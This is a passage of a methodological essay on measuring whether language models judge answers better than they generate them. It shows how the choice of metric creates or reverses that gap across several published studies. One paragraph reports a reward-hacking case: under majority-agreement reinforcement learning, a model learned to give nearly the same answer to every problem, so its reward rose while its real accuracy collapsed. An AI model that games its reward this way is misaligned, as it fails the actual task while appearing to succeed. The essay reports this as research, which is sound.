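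The relative gaps are very noisy on this task. For 5 of the 23 models tested, the relative and absolute gaps have different signs. Llama-3 70B's relative gap of −36% probably comes from a few puzzles that it almost always solved and then filtered badly, since its overall accuracy fell by less than one point.

### Saturated tests

On a saturated test, the generator is nearly always right, so choosing among its answers can add almost nothing to its score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* (September 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%.

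If the model's accuracy per attempt is 97.6%, the best-of-2 gap is at most 0.976 × 0.024, or about 2.3 points, even with a perfect judge. The limit is lower if the model always solves some problems and often fails others. Drawing more answers barely raises the limit. Later in September, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model had solved the last unsolved problem in the set. An oracle with enough attempts might therefore reach 100%, but the gap would still be only 2.4 points.

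At *p* = 0.976, a judge with a pairwise accuracy of 0.8 would have an absolute gap of 1.4 points, compared with 15 points at *p* = 0.5. Its relative gap and share of headroom would both be close to 60%, but they would be hard to measure. Estimating the share to within ±10 points takes about 250 mixed pairs, meaning pairs with one right and one wrong answer. At *p* = 0.5, half of all pairs are mixed, so about 490 questions with one pair each are enough. At *p* = 0.976, fewer than 5% are mixed, so the tester needs about 5,250 questions. Sampling each question many times would produce more mixed pairs, but most would come from the same few questions.

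It's better to use harder problems. If the generator's accuracy on each is between 30% and 70%, at least 42% of pairs will be mixed. A tester who picks such problems from a larger set should estimate their difficulty from one batch of answers and measure the gap on a fresh batch, since some problems will qualify only because the model happened to make an unusual number of mistakes in the first batch.

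## When the choice of metric creates, removes or reverses a gap

Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time on every question, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones, with independent errors. The four scores below all measure this judge, and they range from 5 points below the generator's accuracy to 9 points above it.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Minus generator accuracy (0.70) |
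|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.710 | +0.010 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.650 | −0.050 |
| Best-of-2 accuracy | 0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.65 | 0.763 | +0.063 |
| Precision after filtering | 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.15) | 0.789 | +0.089 |

In the last row, 0.56 is the share of all answers that are right and accepted (0.7 × 0.8), and 0.15 is the share that are wrong and accepted (0.3 × 0.5).

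Only best-of-2 accuracy and precision can fairly be compared with the generator's accuracy. Both measure the share of kept answers that are right, and a judge that guessed would score 0.70 on either. The two scores differ because best-of-2 keeps one of two answers even if the judge rejects both, while filtering discards everything the judge rejects, including 14 of every 70 right answers. So only someone who can sample again or leave questions unanswered can get the 8.9-point gain from filtering.

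Raw accuracy counts correct verdicts, not correct answers, so the +0.010 means only that this judge gives one more correct verdict per hundred than a judge that accepts every answer.

Subtracting from balanced accuracy is worse, because a judge that knows nothing scores 0.50 however good the generator is. The difference then depends heavily on the generator. Here is the same judge with generators of different strength:

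| Generator accuracy | Raw accuracy gap | Balanced accuracy gap | Best-of-2 gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.063 | +0.107 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.075 | +0.115 |
| 0.7 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.063 | +0.089 |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.027 | +0.035 |

Plotting the raw or balanced accuracy gap against generator strength would make discrimination appear to start far ahead of generation and then fall behind it, even though the judge is the same in every row.

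Pooling answers to different questions inflates precision, as it does the AUROC. Suppose a generator gets 90% of its answers right on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and there are equally many of each. A judge accepts every answer to an easy question and a random tenth of the answers to a hard one. Of all the answers it accepts, 83% are right, compared with 50% before filtering, so filtering seems to add 33 points. But within each question, filtering doesn't change accuracy on average. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the accuracy after filtering for each question and then averaging over questions, which gives this judge a gap of zero.

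### Eight gaps for one model

Published results can vary just as much. Song and colleagues measured Qwen-1.5 14B's gap on GSM8K in eight ways, using the four judging methods described earlier. Without filtering, the model's accuracy was 63.87%.

| How the model judged its answers | Which answers it kept | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Top 30% for each question | −2.04 |
| Multiple choice | Top 20% for each question | −5.61 |
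| Multiple choice | Probability of "Correct" at least 0.7 | +2.36 |
| Multiple choice | Probability of "Correct" at least 0.8 | −1.06 |
| Reasoned verdict | "Correct" | +1.79 |
| Reasoned score | 8 or higher | +1.69 |
| Reasoned score | 9 or higher | +2.00 |
| Tournament | Winners after five rounds | +3.16 |

The range is almost nine points, too wide to be sampling noise. Even if the gaps on individual questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error over the test's 1,320 questions would be only about 0.8 points.

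The four multiple-choice results are the most informative because they use the same kind of score and differ only in the cut-off. Making either type of cut-off stricter lowered accuracy, so this model's highest scores seem the least reliable. A tester would report a modest ability to discriminate if they used only the 0.7 cut-off, but worse-than-chance judgement if they kept the top 20%.

The choice of metric can also change which of two models looks like the better judge. If each model keeps its top 20% by multiple choice, the gap is +7.42 points for Qwen-1.5 7B and −5.61 for the 14B model. If the cutoff is instead a reasoned score of at least 9, the gap is +0.70 for the 7B model and +2.00 for the 14B model.

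Of the 21 models in the table, 10, including Qwen-1.5 14B, have at least one positive and one negative gap, though some of the negative gaps are within half a point of zero. Qwen-2 0.5B has the widest range, from −6.59 to +4.59.

This affects the paper's conclusion that small models can't improve themselves. Song and colleagues write that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have gaps of zero or below with nearly all methods. Their table supports this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has six negative gaps out of eight. But Qwen-2 0.5B has seven positive gaps, and Llama-2 7B has seven positive gaps and one of zero. Most of these two models' gaps are tiny with the methods that ask for reasoning, so the table would support a weaker claim about those methods.

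Anyone who takes the highest of the eight results as the model's real ability, and blames the others on poor prompts, should choose the prompt and cut-off on one set of questions and measure the gap on another, or noise will inflate the result. Even the highest single result may understate what the model can do. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed both the multiple-choice and reasoned-score filters, the gap for Qwen-2 1.5B was 7.68 points, compared with 5.27 for multiple choice alone and 2.78 for the reasoned score alone, evidently because the two prompts caught different mistakes.

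Another way to measure the gap is to train a model on its filtered answers and see how much its accuracy improves. Some of that improvement can have nothing to do with the model's ability to judge answers. After one round of training, the 7B and 14B Qwen-1.5 models improved by more than their measured gaps. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting. The models had learned to put their answers in the place the strict grader checked, and a more flexible grader would have accepted many of the earlier answers.

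### Different quantities with the same name

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* defines its gap as pass@*k* minus the accuracy of the selected answers, which is the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of an oracle. Song and colleagues use the same name for the improvement from filtering. A better judge therefore makes the first gap smaller and the second larger.

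For the judge at the start of this section, pass@2 is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and best-of-2 accuracy is 0.763, so the loss is 0.147. The gain is 0.063. The two always add up to what an oracle could gain over a single sample:

(selected − *p*) + (pass@*k* − selected) = pass@*k* − *p*

Here the gain and the loss add up to 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. For a fixed set of answers this total is constant, so any increase in the gain reduces the loss by the same amount. If the number of samples changes, both can grow. With eight samples, the same judge gains 0.089 and loses 0.211. Two papers could therefore both report that this judge's gap grew with more samples, even though one measured the gain, where an increase is good, and the other measured the loss, where an increase is bad.

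Davidson and colleagues add two more definitions, one for candidates that a tester supplies (shown here without the correction for guessing) and one for a model judging its own answer. The four definitions give this judge the following values, assuming it does equally well on supplied candidates:

| Who uses the definition | What it subtracts | This judge | Effect of a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
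| Song and colleagues | Accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before | +0.089 | Larger |
| *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* | Pass@*k* minus accuracy of the selected answers | +0.147 at *k* = 2 | Smaller |
| Davidson and colleagues, supplied candidates | Balanced accuracy minus generator accuracy | −0.050 | Larger |
| Davidson and colleagues, own answer | Raw accuracy minus generator accuracy | +0.010 | Larger |

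The "generator-validator gap" of Rodriguez and colleagues measures consistency rather than an advantage of one skill over the other, so it doesn't fit in this table.

### Is a majority vote a judge?

A majority vote samples several answers and returns the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement between a model's answers as an "intrinsic verification criterion" and describes majority voting as a way to use a positive generation–verification gap. By contrast, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* classes majority voting as a method that involves no verification.

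A majority vote can improve accuracy, but it isn't discrimination under the definitions used here, because no judge looks at any answer. In the opening example, suppose all the wrong answers to a question are the same. A vote among three answers is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, compared with 0.781 when the judge picks from three answers. Voting would do better still if the wrong answers differed from each other, because they would split the vote.

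The vote helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If the generator were right 30% of the time and always made the same mistake, a vote among three answers would lower accuracy from 30% to about 22%. A vote between two answers does nothing, since they either agree or tie.

Other methods may seem to work or not, depending on whether voting counts as verification. In the comparison below, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered each question in four maths, science and general knowledge sets 100 times, and several methods chose among the answers. Weaver is the paper's own system, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. The percentages are averages over the four sets, and the differences are in percentage points.

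| Method | Accuracy | Minus first sample | Minus majority vote | Pass@100 minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 68.4% | 0 | −3.8 | 23.5 |
| Self-verification | 68.2% | −0.2 | −4.0 | 23.7 |
| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% | +0.7 | −3.1 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | +3.8 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | +4.3 | +0.5 | 19.2 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | +19.3 | +15.5 | 4.2 |

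Averaging ten reward models looks slightly useful compared with a single sample but harmful compared with a vote, which needs no judge. The top-ranked reward model gains 4.3 points over a single sample but only 0.5 over the vote. A single sample is the right baseline for testing whether a judge can discriminate, but to decide whether the judge is worth using, it should be compared with the vote.

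Weaver beats both baselines comfortably, but its judges are other models, so its result doesn't show that Llama can recognise its own mistakes. The self-verification method, which uses more repeated checks instead of combining different judges, gained nothing here. The paper gives this method's average as 66.9%, which would be a loss of 1.5 points, but the four results in the same row average 68.2%.

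Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers, and its accuracy peaked at roughly twice the base model's. With longer training on a harder set of problems, the reward rose sharply while accuracy on other tests collapsed, as the model learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

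A model in that state has almost no gap under either definition, because nearly all its answers to a question agree. The same paper trained a model on just 30 competition problems without using their answers. That model also settled on one answer for nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Both gaps would again be close to zero, which is a good reason to report the generator's accuracy next to any gap.

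### Do models verify facts better than they produce them?

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions. Their reasoning was that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking an answer should add little. They tested this on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of trivia-style questions. The models generated their own answers and filtered them with the multiple-choice prompt. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models:

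| Model | Accuracy | Gap, keeping the top-rated answers | Gap, keeping scores of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.51% | −0.06 points | −0.05 points |
| 1.5B | 13.87% | +0.04 points | +0.02 points |
| 7B | 29.09% | +0.79 points | −0.05 points |
| 72B | 41.45% | +0.28 points | −0.05 points |

Other families did no better, with gaps ranging from −1.99 to +0.32 points for Qwen-1.5 and from −2.31 to +0.76 for Llama-2. The Llama-2 table may contain an error, because it lists the 70B model as less accurate than the 13B model and exactly as accurate as Qwen-2 7B.

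Davidson and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models on 150 invented facts, each written in ten ways, and the models could judge supplied answers before they could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout for Phi-4 Mini. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

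The same paper tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers. For each fact, a model had to produce the value, accept the true value and reject a false one. The false values were close to the true ones. For example, false index values were off by up to 2% and false game scores by up to 10 points.

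The table gives averages over the three datasets. The raw gap is the one the paper reports. The next column uses the paper's correction for guessing, which subtracts 0.5 from balanced accuracy. The last column rescales balanced accuracy, *V*, to 2*V* − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1, the same range as generation.

| Model | Generation | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | Gap after subtracting 0.5 | Gap after rescaling |
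|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | +0.28 | −0.22 | +0.01 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | +0.39 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | +0.18 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.02 |

Depending on the metric, GPT 5.4 therefore verifies facts much better than it generates them, much worse, or about equally well, even though the two underlying scores are the same. Rescaling makes the most sense of the three metrics. Suppose a model knows a share *G* of the facts, generates and verifies those perfectly, and guesses when asked to verify the rest. Its balanced accuracy will be *G* + (1 − *G*)/2, so it will have a raw gap of (1 − *G*)/2 even though it can't verify anything it couldn't have generated. The predicted raw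 gap is 0.275 for GPT 5.4 and 0.175 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the measured gaps are 0.28 and 0.18. The prediction is within about 0.02 of the measurement for every model except GPT 5.4 nano.

So on average, the 50% floor accounts for practically the whole gap. It also explains why the gap widens with distillation, the training of smaller models to imitate larger ones. Davidson and colleagues attribute the widening to distillation itself, but (1 − *G*)/2 grows whenever generation gets worse. After rescaling, the gap is flat across the Gemini models and shrinks in the GPT family.

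Refusals also account for some of the raw gap. Several models, especially GPT 5.4 nano, declined to produce values they were unlikely to know, but no model refused to verify one. Because a refusal counts as a failure to generate, making these models guess could only raise their generation scores and shrink the gap further.

Averaging accuracy on true and false statements can also hide changes. With more reasoning effort, the share of true statements that GPT 5.4 mini accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. Balanced accuracy, which averages these two rates, rose by about four points, whereas a test of only true statements would show a 20-point improvement and a test of only false statements an 11-point decline.

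### What is left after correcting for guessing

The rescaled gap is close to zero on average, but there is a real gap in at least one case. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, compared with the 75% expected if it guessed about every game it couldn't recall. After rescaling, the gap is +0.18, with a margin of roughly ±0.10 if the errors in the three percentages are independent. Davidson and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a gap, so the gap is probably larger here than in a typical case. For the average to be close to zero, the rescaled gap must also be negative for some other facts.

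This fits the pattern the paper proposes, in which models can neither produce nor verify facts they have rarely seen, can only verify facts they have seen moderately often, and can do both with facts they have seen often. The order in which the skills appeared in the training experiment doesn't depend on subtracting one score from another, so the 50% floor can't explain it. If verification is well above 50% while generation is near zero, the model has learned something it can't yet produce.

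The model may have learned only part of the fact, though. To check that the models weren't accepting everything, the experimenters asked them whether the invented answers applied to real things, such as whether the invented drug "Hoibalbali" cures malaria. A model could answer no without knowing which invented disease the drug cures. Swapping the answers to two invented facts would be a stricter test, because the model would have to know which answer belongs to which question.

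Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gaps on Natural Questions were near zero because the models tested had already seen the facts often enough for the two skills to converge. This can explain at most the questions the models got right, and the Qwen-2 models answered only 7% to 41% correctly.

A simpler explanation is that the judge evaluated different answers in the two studies. When a model can recognise a fact but never produce it, none of its own samples are correct, so filtering them gains nothing, however well the model judges. The measure used by Song and colleagues must therefore be zero in the same range where Davidson and colleagues find verification ahead of generation, so the two findings can both be true.

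The filtering gap would also be small if the model almost always gave the same answer to each question. Suppose it always gets 39% of the questions right, always gets 56% wrong, and gets the other 5% right half the time. Its accuracy would be 41.5%, about the same as Qwen-2 72B's. A perfect judge would gain only 2.5 points, and the judge from the start of this section would gain about 0.6. Song and colleagues don't report pass@*k* for Natural Questions, so we can't tell from their results whether the models judged badly or had little to choose from. Their results for this test come only from the multiple-choice prompt, which they found less stable than the prompts that ask for reasoning. The near-zero average that Jiang and colleagues found on TriviaQA could also reflect either bad judging or a lack of answers to choose from, since their models also chose among their own answers.

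One experiment could distinguish these explanations. For each question, a tester could add the right answer to a set of the model's own wrong answers and measure how often the model picks the right one. They could then run ordinary filtering on the same questions. If the model usually picked the right answer in the first test but filtering didn't help, the limit would be its samples rather than its judgement.

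### Scoring each skill against people

Changing the metric can make generation look stronger than discrimination. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compares models with people on each skill and finds that, relative to people, models do better at generation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these results differ from theirs because the paper tests a different class of task. That may be part of the reason, but a change of metric alone can reverse the gap.

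Suppose a model writes a correct answer 60% of the time and picks the right answer from a pair 80% of the time. People taking the same tests score 40% and 95%. The model is 20 points ahead of people in generation and 15 points behind in discrimination, so generation looks like its stronger skill by 35 points. But

(*D*ₘ − *D*ₕ) − (*G*ₘ − *G*ₕ) = (*D*ₘ − *G*ₘ) − (*D*ₕ − *G*ₕ)

where m stands for the model and h for people. The right-hand side is the model's own raw gap, 20 points, minus people's raw gap, 55 points. A negative result means only that the model's gap is smaller than people's.

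Comparing a model with people has one advantage. Guessing earns both of them 50% on the pairwise test, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it out. But the units for discrimination and generation still don't match. If people score 95% at discrimination and 40% at generation, a model can beat them by at most 5 points at discrimination but by up to 60 at generation. The comparison therefore favors generation whenever people are nearly perfect judges and mediocre writers.

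Putting both on the best-of-2 scale avoids this. If every question is equally hard, and the model and people each choose between two of their own answers, the model gains 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 14.4 points and people gain 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 21.6 points. People gain more from discrimination than the model does, but that isn't evidence that the model writes better than it judges.

The result also depends on which people take the test. If the baseline instead comes from experts who score 90% in generation and 97% in discrimination, the same model is 30 points behind in generation and 17 behind in discrimination. Discrimination now looks like its stronger skill. Anyone using a human baseline should therefore say who the people were, whether they had the same time and materials for both tasks, and whose answers they judged.
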